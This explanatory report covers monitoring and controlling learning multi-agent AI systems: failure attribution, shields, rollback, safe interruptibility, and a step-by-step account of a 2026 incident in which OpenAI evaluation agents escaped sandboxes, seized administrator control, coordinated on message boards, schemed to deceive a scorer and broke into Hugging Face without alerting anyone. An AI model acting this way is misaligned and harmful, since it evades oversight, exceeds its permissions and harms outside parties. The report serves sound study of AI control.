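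The second argument needs two corrections. First, the paper says the chance of such a false alarm approaches 1. That is too strong for a single check, since a shift of four standard deviations would cross a limit set at three only 84% of the time, but an alarm is almost certain after several checks. Second, the paper says a fixed baseline detects harmful drift. The proof doesn't cover this claim, and a fixed chart could easily miss drift that stays within its limits.

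Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitoring procedure can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful agent. They also conjecture that for any particular pattern of slow harm, someone could design a monitor that catches it. If both conjectures are right, no monitor will be permanently sufficient, but it will always be possible to design a better one for a known threat.

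The proof about moving baselines depends on five assumptions:

- When nothing is wrong, readings are independent of one another and always follow the same continuous distribution.
- Extreme readings are very rare.
- The effect of harmful behaviour on the reading is roughly proportional to the amount of it, up to a limit.
- That effect becomes more predictable as the number of harmful agents grows.
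- Harmful behaviour that is rare at each step changes the reading only slightly from one step to the next.

The lemma needs only the first of these, but it also assumes that the shift changes only the average reading. If the agents' answers also became more varied, for instance, the alarm rate might not return to normal.

The researchers acknowledge that the first assumption doesn't hold in practice or in their own simulation. A group that keeps learning doesn't produce readings from one unchanging distribution, which is why it needs a moving baseline. They expect the results to extend to readings whose dependence fades over time. They state the last three assumptions as conditions rather than deriving them from how agents behave.

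False alarms are also more common when readings depend on each other. If each day's refund rate is independent of the others, the shop's seven-day rate leaves its permitted range of 17–23% by chance about once in a million checks. If each day's rate has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with each further day, the seven-day rate leaves the range about once in 500 checks. An owner should measure the correlation during normal operation before setting the limits.

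### Adding a limit that doesn't move

The shop can combine a moving baseline with a fixed limit on outcomes. The moving baseline catches any sudden change that affects the reading. The fixed limit, such as the shop's cap of three points either side of the approved refund rate, restricts how far one important outcome can move, however slowly. If the refund rate drifted to 24%, the moving baseline would gradually adjust to it, but the rate would still be outside the cap.

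A fixed limit works best for outcomes that legitimate learning shouldn't make worse. In the five-agent experiment, the group's answers kept changing as it learned, but a healthy group still answered the permanent questions almost perfectly. A drop in accuracy on those questions would have been a much clearer warning than a change in the group's overall reading. Helm and colleagues didn't test a fixed accuracy limit, but they found that accuracy fell while the moving chart raised no alarm, which is a good reason to have one.

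Suppose a monitor asks five agents 40 questions each, all with correct answers that never change, and raises an alarm if the group's accuracy falls below 95%. If the agents are normally right 99% of the time, fewer than 1 in 100,000 checks will raise a false alarm. If their accuracy drops to 90%, a single check will detect the drop about 99% of the time. These figures assume independent errors, which is doubtful when agents learn from one another, so the monitor would need to ask more questions to be equally sure.

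A fixed limit doesn't disprove the conjecture, because harm can still occur within the limit or affect an outcome that nobody measures. The limit also needs occasional revision. For example, if a supplier sends a batch of faulty shoes, a refund rate of 25% might be right. Somebody outside the fleet should decide whether to raise the limit, because a limit that follows the agents' behaviour would be another moving baseline.

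### Tracing a failure to one agent

A group-level alarm doesn't identify the agent responsible. Checking every agent's chart brings back the problem of false alarms, so researchers have developed methods that work backwards from the record of a failed task to try to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. The decisive step is usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed.

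The best-known test set, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which people have labelled the agent and the step that caused the failure. The simplest method is to give a language model the whole record of a run and ask it which agent and step caused the failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with three recent models. The method found the right agent about 62% of the time, but the right step only 15–18% of the time.

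Their own method first maps how each step uses information from earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of films, a second agent overlooks an entry, and a later step reports the wrong total. The method identifies the second agent as the source of the error, as did the people who labelled the run. Its best results on Who&When were 72.3% for identifying the responsible agent and 52.7% for identifying the step.

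The same method scored up to 85.4% and 80.3% on a sample from *Who&When Pro*, a larger set with 12,326 failures. Its creators replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, so they knew where each failure began. But even the simplest method found the right step about 70% of the time in this sample. Inserted errors therefore seem much easier to locate than natural ones, and the lower scores are probably a better guide to what owners can expect.

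Incomplete records make failures harder to attribute. Who&When contains what agents produced but not everything they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from outputs alone. They collected 220 failures with full records, including each agent's instructions and inputs, its tool calls and their results, and the design of the system. On average, their best method without reruns found the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the information about the system, it found the right step only 17% of the time. For a learning collective, a full record should also include the notes each agent read, as they were worded at the time.

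Even experts with the full record often disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently examine 289 runs, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code. Kim and colleagues suggest ranking steps by how many experts blame them and starting repairs with those that everyone blames.

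Which agent is responsible for a failure also depends on how responsibility is defined. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, the first agent is responsible under the usual definition. Chen and colleagues instead hold the fact-checker responsible, because the group could still have recovered until the fact-checker failed. An owner may want to repair both agents.

Some group failures have no single culprit. In Han and colleagues' game, collusion needed at least four agents to succeed. When five colluded, correcting any one of them would still have left enough, so by the usual definition no agent was responsible. If exactly four had colluded, correcting any one would have made the collusion fail, so all four would have been responsible.

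The cause can also be something an agent inherited. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs. Success per bug fell from 58.9% to 36.5% when agents had to work with the code that earlier attempts had left behind. In that benchmark, 48% of later failures were attributed to this inherited code, so replacing the agent that failed would often have left the cause in place.

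Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that an investigator can't tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished record. To establish a cause, the investigator has to restore the system to an earlier moment, change only the suspected part of its history and run it again. The shop could restore its fleet to the morning before a series of wrongful refunds, then run it 20 times with a suspect lesson and 20 times without. If the refunds appear in 15 runs with the lesson and 5 without it, the lesson is very likely a cause, but not the only one.

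Restoring the earlier moment exactly is difficult. In a test without a language model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but at the higher of two tool-failure rates, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases because the saved states didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that position too, all 24 matched the original run. Comparing copies only with one another would have missed the fault, so an investigator should also check that an unaltered copy reproduces the original run. Hosted language models may not allow exact replay, in which case the investigator has to compare how often failures occur over many runs.

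These test sets consist of individual failed tasks, but a learning collective may go wrong through hundreds of small changes over several months. To help find when a fault began, an owner can save the shared file and each agent's memory at every release, then test the saved versions on the same customers. With 26 weekly releases, the owner can test the middle one and keep halving the range, finding the release where a lasting fault first appeared in about five comparisons. If the behaviour worsened a little with every release, no single release introduced the fault, and the owner has to choose how far back to go.

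## Blocking, rolling back and stopping

When a monitor shows that something is wrong, the operator can block an action before it takes effect, roll the agents back to an earlier state, or stop them. Blocking usually has to happen faster than a person can react, so software does it. Rolling back and stopping often leave time for a person to decide. But both are harder in a group, because agents pass on what they have learned and can learn from one another's interruptions.

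### A simple controller behind the learning one

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could safely use a controller they could not verify. In a version for learning systems, the learning controller normally operates the system, and a rule determines when to switch between it and a simple, verified fallback controller.

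The rule depends on the recoverable states, from which the fallback controller can keep the system within its bounds. If *R* is the set of these states, the learner may take action *a* in state *s* only if

Next(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *R*

where Next(*s*, *a*) is every state the system could be in at the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over. It has to do so before the system reaches the bound, since by then it may be too late to recover.

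Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight controller uses control laws developed for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses older ones from the 747. The shop could fall back on fixed rules that refund damaged goods up to £20 and send every other complaint to a person.

The safety proof covers the fallback, the switching rule and *R*, so the learner can change without a new proof. In a group, however, *R* may depend on the other agents. For example, a car whose fallback is to brake hard needs the car behind it to leave enough room. If the car behind learns to follow more closely, some states are no longer recoverable, even though the first car has not changed.

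### The loss of an X-15

An adaptive controller called the MH-96 contributed to the loss of an X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, on 15 November 1967. The MH-96 continually adjusted its gain, which is how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error. The aircraft needed a high gain in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain causes overcorrection in denser air.

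According to NASA's account, the pilot, Michael Adams, reached 266,000 feet after an electrical disturbance degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at Mach 5. Adams came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, with a good chance of recovering. Then the MH-96 began to oscillate, which prevented it from lowering its gain as the air became denser. The aircraft pitched more and more violently until it broke up at around 65,000 feet, killing Adams. The accident board blamed the loss of control on distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, and it blamed the break-up on the adaptive system.

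A Simplex-style rule could have compared the gain with the air pressure and switched to a fixed, lower gain without relying on a pilot who had just come out of a spin, though this might not have saved the aircraft. The third X-15 broke up on its 65th flight. By the rule of three, the 64 earlier flights could only show that the risk of a break-up was below about 5% per flight.

### How early to step in

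An intervention takes time, and the group can get worse in the meantime. The trigger level therefore has to be

trigger = limit − (fastest rise × time to react)

Suppose a service can take at most 100 requests a second. Ten agents use it, and each can raise its rate by 0.2 requests a second every second, so the total can rise by 2 every second. If it takes 15 seconds to stop the rise, the operator has to trigger the stop when the total reaches 100 − 2 × 15 = 70 requests a second. With twenty agents, the trigger is 100 − 4 × 15 = 40. Doubling the group therefore reduces each agent's equal share of the trigger rate from 7 requests a second to 2. With 34 agents, the trigger falls below zero, so the operator has to react faster or limit how quickly each agent can speed up.

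The reaction time includes the wait for the next measurement, the time to decide, and the time the command takes to reach every agent. If the monitor reads the rate every 10 seconds, 10 of the 15 seconds may pass before it detects anything.

The fastest rise in the formula has to be a limit that software enforces, because a learner may find a way to exceed the fastest rise seen so far. If the ten agents learned to speed up twice as fast, a trigger of 70 would let the total reach 130. The formula also assumes a steady rise. If the rate can double every five seconds, it can grow eightfold in 15 seconds, so the trigger has to be 12.5.

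### Building a shield

A shield uses the same kind of look-ahead to check each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Its example is a 100-litre water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, if the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds.

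The shield needs this rough model of the tank and a formal statement of the property. An algorithm combines them into a game in which the surroundings choose the water flows and the agent chooses the valve setting. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The algorithm finds the set *W* of states from which the agent can always avoid breaking the property, whatever the surroundings do. In each state, the shield then allows

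{*a* : every state that can follow *s* and *a* is in *W*}

The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The trigger formula gives nearly the same limit, because three seconds at 2 litres a second add 6 litres, which would bring a tank holding 94 litres to 100. The shield doesn't need information about how the agent learns, and it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation according to the model.

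A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice. If it replaces the action, the designer can either punish the agent for the unsafe choice or give it whatever reward the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield has to stay on after training with either option, since even punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making unsafe choices.

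In a driving simulation, an agent without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed. The shield took two seconds to compute.

The guarantee holds only while the real tank behaves as the model allows. If the tank does something the model rules out, such as filling at 3 litres a second, the agent wins the game under the construction's rules, whatever happens afterwards. The operator should therefore treat any event outside the model as an alarm.

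Building a model also takes a lot of work, though software can now do it for some simulated worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a grid-world simulator with a single command, then computes the shield once before training. In one example, the agent has to avoid an opponent, and the tool computes the shield for the opponent's worst possible behavior.

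No such simulator exists for everything a customer might write to a refund agent, so the best place for a shield is around the agent's tools, such as the shop's payment service. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, warn that an agent can ignore safety instructions in its prompt, so those instructions can't replace a shield.

A shield can also fail because it receives wrong information. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent that checked new customers missed two matches on a sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A shield that forbade accepting anyone on the list would have missed the same two matches if it had relied on that rule.

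### One shield or several

Two agents can collide even when each one's action would be safe on its own. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to prevent this. The first uses a central shield that checks the agents' joint action and, if it is unsafe, changes as few individual actions as possible. The second divides the map into blocks, each with its own shield. An agent can cross from one block to another only if both shields allow it; otherwise it stays where it is.

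Both designs prevented every collision in tests with two agents on four maps. The smaller shields made journeys slightly longer, by 0.3 to 2.1 steps on average, partly because agents had to wait at the borders. But the researchers couldn't compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents.

They also tried larger penalties for collisions instead of a shield. With a basic learning method in which each agent ignored the others, no penalty reliably eliminated collisions. On two of the maps, agents facing high penalties learned to give up on reaching their destinations.

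Block shields still need to communicate at the borders. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) instead gives each agent a shield that works without communication once the system is running. The main example is a line of cars. Each car sees only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Every second it chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and it must keep the distance between 0 and 200 metres.

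For most of the cars, no shield can by itself guarantee that the car won't hit the one in front. Another car could run into it from behind, and in the model a damaged car can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by working from the back of the line to the front. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it won't hit the next car. The next car's shield relies on that guarantee and provides one for the car ahead of it, and so on. Each shield relies only on guarantees already established, so the argument isn't circular.

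| Study | Group | Central shield | Several smaller shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Two agents on four maps | No collisions | No collisions |
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Four agents, two tasks | Not feasible | No collisions in training, compared with about 207 and 14,419 without a shield |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Three cars, distance limit cut to 50 metres | 78 minutes to compute | 3 seconds to compute |
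| Brorholt and colleagues | Three cars, full 200 metres | Less than 3% complete after 12 hours | 6.5 seconds for one shield, which also works for ten cars |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Chemical plant with ten units | Not feasible | Under 1 second to compute |

One shield can serve every car because they all face the same problem, so a longer line doesn't need a new one.

The ten-car test also shows that safety can reduce performance. An unshielded learning method usually did far worse than the shielded cars, largely because of penalties for crashes. But its best result was better than theirs, with a score of 16,854 compared with 26,435, where a lower score means the cars kept closer together. It achieved this by driving very close and risking a crash.

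An engineer still has to choose the guarantees by hand, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art". Also, if the owner of one car switches off its shield, the shield of the car in front loses a guarantee it relies on. A company that runs the whole line can prevent this, but on a public road each car may have a different owner.

The fallback in a Simplex design raises a similar choice, because the whole group needn't switch when one agent is in trouble. Brorholt and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhang and Bastani in which a central component looks for a small set of agents that must use their backup controllers while the others carry on. The component simulates each step in advance, which requires predictable surroundings, and having one component decide for every agent limits the size of the group.

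### Rolling back a lesson that has spread

Blocking an agent's action does not undo the learning that led to it. Suppose one agent learns something harmful, and each agent that has learned it teaches it to two new agents every hour. After three hours, 27 agents have learned it. Rolling the first agent back to its state before it learned this leaves 26 others. An hour later there could be 78, and the first agent may have learned it again from one of them.

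If the operator restores a share *f* of the *h* holders just before each round of sharing, the number after that round is

*h*′ = 3(1 − *f*)*h*

The lesson dies out only if *f*, the fraction of agents the operator restores, is above two thirds. If the operator restores 18 of the 27 agents, the nine that still have the lesson bring the number with it back to 27 within an hour. It is usually better to stop the agents from sharing, restore all of them, and then let them share again.

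The operator also has to restore every place where the lesson could be.

| What the operator restores | What this removes | How the lesson can survive | What else is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything the model learned in later training | An agent reads it in its notes or the shared store | All useful training since the saved copy |
| One agent's memory | The agent's own notes and saved skills | Other agents still hold it, or the weights have absorbed it | Useful notes, and the agent's record of what it has done |
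| The shared store | The copy that future readers would find | An agent that has already read it writes it back | Every agent's later contributions |

An operator can repair memories and shared stores more selectively if each note records its author and the notes that its author had read. The operator can then trace a bad lesson from one note to the next and delete only the affected notes. This can still miss a copy that an agent has reworded without recording the source. Training blends many lessons into the same weights, so the practical way to remove a bad lesson from them is usually to return to an earlier copy and train again without the bad data.

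Clearing only the shared store is particularly unreliable. In the OpenAI agent incident of 2026, a message board came back after being wiped.

The restored copies also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose agent A saves its memory at 9:00 and 11:00, and agent B at 10:00 and 12:00. At 10:30, B tells A that it has settled a customer's claim. At 11:15, A learns a bad lesson and passes it to B. A can return to its 11:00 copy, but B's 12:00 copy contains the lesson, so B has to return to 10:00. B then has no memory of settling the claim, but A's copy records that it did. To make their memories agree, A has to go back to 9:00. The computer scientist Brian Randell described this domino effect in 1975. An operator can avoid it by saving every agent and the shared store at the same moment, while no messages are in transit.

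### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback doesn't reverse what the agents have already done. If the shop's fleet pays 40 wrongful refunds of £10 on Tuesday, restoring Monday's memories won't recover the £400. It will also erase the agents' record of the payments, so a customer who asks again on Wednesday could be paid twice. The rollback must therefore leave the payment log unchanged, and the restored agents must check it before they pay anyone.

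Restoring an earlier version may also leave the cause of the problem in place. If the operator restored the refund agent studied by Shao and colleagues to round 50 and let it learn from customer ratings as before, it could easily make the same mistake again. Mirto and colleagues list changing workflows, along with memory and updates, as causes of drift, and restoring an agent won't reverse changes to workflows. Customers who discovered that a certain phrase earned a refund will also try it on the restored agents.

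The operator also needs to keep saved copies for longer than a fault can go unnoticed. If the slowest faults take three months to appear and the shop keeps only eight weekly copies, every copy may already contain the fault.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

Cutting an agent's power is usually easy, but a learning agent may treat the interruption as part of its task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. If we count each trip as one job, these interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted the boxes from outside.

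Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up learning what it would have learned without interruptions. Their method makes the interruption temporarily replace the agent's own choice of action. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules estimate the value of an action as follows:

- Q-learning: reward + *γ* × value of the **best** next action
- Sarsa: reward + *γ* × value of the next action **actually taken**

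Here *γ* is the weight given to the future, which we set to 1 for this example. Going outside earns nothing by itself. The next action is either carrying a box, worth 1, or an enforced shutdown, worth 0. Q-learning counts only the better of the two, so it values going outside at 1 however often people interrupt. Sarsa averages what happened and gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action the agent would have chosen instead of the enforced one.

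The proof for Q-learning has conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, so an interruption can't always succeed. One permitted formula for the chance that it takes effect at step *t* is

*θ* = 1 − *c*/ln *t*

where *c* is between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, about one press of the stop button in 14 would still have no effect after a million steps. The agent makes a fresh draw at every step, so holding the button down for two steps reduces this to about 1 in 190. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot in the rain, but an emergency stop has to work every time.

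The proof also requires that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover agents that can make irreversible mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct. If the operator stops a refund agent because it has learned to buy good ratings, a safely interruptible agent will go back to buying them afterwards. The operator has to correct the reward before restarting the agent.

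### Learning from somebody else's interruptions

In a group, an agent can also learn from interruptions to others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Both cars get a higher reward for arriving sooner, and Adam's braking slows them both. But Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty for doing so. Adam is then afraid to brake even if there is snow on the road.

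Giving each car a safely interruptible learning rule wouldn't solve this. The original definition also compares an agent's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, which in a group depends on what everyone else does. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define a group as safely interruptible if it keeps exploring and if the interruptions don't affect how its members update their estimates:

P(new estimate | old estimates, situation, action, *θ*) = P(new estimate | old estimates, situation, action)

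Q-learning meets the second condition for agents that see everyone's actions. If Adam's car brakes in front of Bob's, Bob's car records what happened in the same way whether Adam or his car made the decision.

The condition fails when agents see only their own actions. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both go left, while an agent that goes right always earns 0.6. If the first agent goes left 90% of the time, the second earns 0.9 on average by going left. An operator then forces the first agent to go right half the time. The second agent can't see this, but it finds that going left now earns only 0.45 on average, so it learns to go right.

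El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents can be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and leave the affected experiences out of their learning. In the example, the second agent would ignore the rounds in which the operator intervened, and its estimate would return to 0.9. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted experience is itself likely to bias what an agent learns. The proof shows that this bias can be avoided, but only in a setting where there are finitely many situations and every agent can see the current one.

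Even then, the result has a gap, which El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge. Interruptions can make the group visit some situations more often than others. If the group could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, the interruptions may affect which one it reaches.

None of these proofs covers agents that learn by writing notes. An agent might write "Operators step in after the fifth refund in an hour" in the shared file, and the whole fleet would learn to stop at four. The shop can imitate the remedy by tagging everything the agents write during and after an intervention, and keeping it out of the shared file until a person has read it. The tags have to come from software that the agents can't edit, because otherwise the agents could remove unwelcome evidence by marking it as an interruption.

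### Trading halts as a stop for a whole group

Stock exchanges have decades of experience stopping a large group whose members learn from one another. In the United States, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped the market on four days in March 2020, and the fall didn't reach 13% on any of them.

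China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5% and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. Both thresholds were reached that day. On 7 January, the market fell 5% shortly after opening, paused, and reached the 7% threshold within about two minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. Traders who expected a halt probably rushed to sell before it began, which made the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the evidence for it in other markets is mixed. In China, the second threshold was so close to the first that anyone who waited risked being unable to sell that day.

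Traders who sell early are learning from an interruption, much as Bob's car did. An operator who publishes a trigger for a fleet of agents should therefore test how the agents behave just below it. A hidden or randomly varied trigger would be harder to anticipate, but the agents could still learn roughly where it is. It would also be harder for outsiders to check whether the operator had followed the rule.

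Even a very short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the most important share-index future for five seconds, and its price then steadied and began to recover. The pause didn't undo any trades, but exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 because their prices were more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. This rollback was possible because the exchanges had a complete record of who had bought what.

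A halt also has to cover every way the group can act. If an exchange stopped trading in shares but not in the linked futures and options, selling could continue in those markets. Similarly, stopping the agents' messages while leaving the shared file open only moves their communication to the file.

Work also keeps arriving after the agents stop. If the shop halts its fleet, 600 complaints a day still come in, and each needs an answer or a transfer to a person within 24 hours. If one person can handle 60 a day, the shop needs ten people on call, or a fallback that can deal with the simple cases. Without either, a duty manager who suspects a problem will hesitate to halt the fleet.

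Restarting also needs a plan. After a halt, American exchanges collect orders and reopen each share with an auction, so trading resumes at a single price. The shop could restart two of its agents first and compare their decisions with those of the people covering for them before restarting the other four.

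## The OpenAI agent incident of 2026, step by step

In July 2026, AI agents running in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer was using these agents, so the incident is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. But it left an unusually full record of a large group of agents learning from one another.

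Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the agents' behaviour from April onwards and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

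### The test and its shared store

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how much the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and other agents.

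About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate but never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use with more safeguards. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard customer instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the same benchmark. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure.

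OpenAI let the agents fetch the software packages they needed from an internal service called Artifactory. Agents could also leave text there for others to read, which made it a shared store, though OpenAI hadn't intended this.

### From the first note to the alert

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, an agent left a note asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, the notes had helped agents reach the internet. | Around 26 May, one OpenAI team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access. |
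| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the run and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic put the store out of action on 4 July. | Responders found the unauthorised control and rebuilt the store, which also erased the notes. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
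| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw and started new message boards. | Network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to get out, but it found another route. |
| 10–13 July | Agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials, broke in and took private data and code. | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. |
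| 19–20 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. It found the connection with Hugging Face a day later. |

The main July board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked other agents for ideas. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

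### What training changed and what the notes changed

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning that its models had produced during training. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by comparing outputs. It copied the original instead and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. In one run, agents also increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent in that run, so a monitor that only counted messages would have missed a sharp rise in its more serious forms, such as agents passing on data they weren't meant to share.

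These changes were in the model's weights, so they survived the 6 July rebuild, which erased only the notes. The main model had trained while an earlier board existed. The first agents known to have used the main July board started work at about 21:00 on 7 July, and within 19 hours agents were posting messages in the rebuilt store. But the agent that started the main board seems to have come up with the idea on its own, judging from its written reasoning. Training had probably made the model tend to look for such channels without giving it a memory of any particular one.

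The July agents were being evaluated rather than trained, so what they learned from one another came through their messages. On 9 July, for instance, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but it went unused. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, and others copied it. By the end of 13 July, agents had used mailboxes for about 19,500 messages.

Through the board, agents also spread the mistaken belief that a scorer would examine how they had obtained each flag. They had concluded this from reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting them. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the check they expected. This led them to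 Hugging Face, where they hoped to find out how the scorer worked.

On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to regain administrator control.

To measure the effects of training and the old notes separately, OpenAI could run four groups on the same tasks in a properly sealed environment. Two groups would use a version of the model saved before cheating increased, and two would use a later version. For each version, one group would start with an empty store and the other with the old notes. If the later version built boards more often even when it started with an empty store, training would be a cause. If both versions misbehaved more with the old notes than without them, the notes would also be a cause.

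### How the attack spread

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's systems disclose private information, and another confirmed it on the board. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Over 90% of these joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly, and they made up at least 480 of the roughly 700 attackers. As in the collusion game of Han and colleagues, a success that every agent could read about drew in others.

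OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them, and the 533 had already spent hours on a forbidden channel before the attack began. Their behavior therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten agents would attack a company if they had the chance.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reasons for going ahead: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

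Other agents occasionally held one another back. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools classified around 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and roughly 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. If the classifications are right, keeping solutions off the internet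 would have removed only part of the temptation.

### The coordinator that nobody appointed

On 9 July, the agent that had started the board handed its work to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed work on. The newcomer accounted for nearly 20% of all assignments on 9 July but about 5% two days later, as other coordinators became more active.

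In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The coordinator also had some agents recruit others for risky experiments, preferably agents with little of their budget left. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while producing information that was useful only to the others. These experiments would have made little sense if each agent had pursued only its own score.

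Other agents directed most of the attack on Hugging Face. The analysis identified eleven main coordinators, all of which had stopped running by early 12 July. Activity then fell sharply, but many ordinary agents had stopped at the same moment, so we can't tell how much the loss of the coordinators contributed to the fall.

### The tasks no model had solved

No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the benchmark, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

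(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

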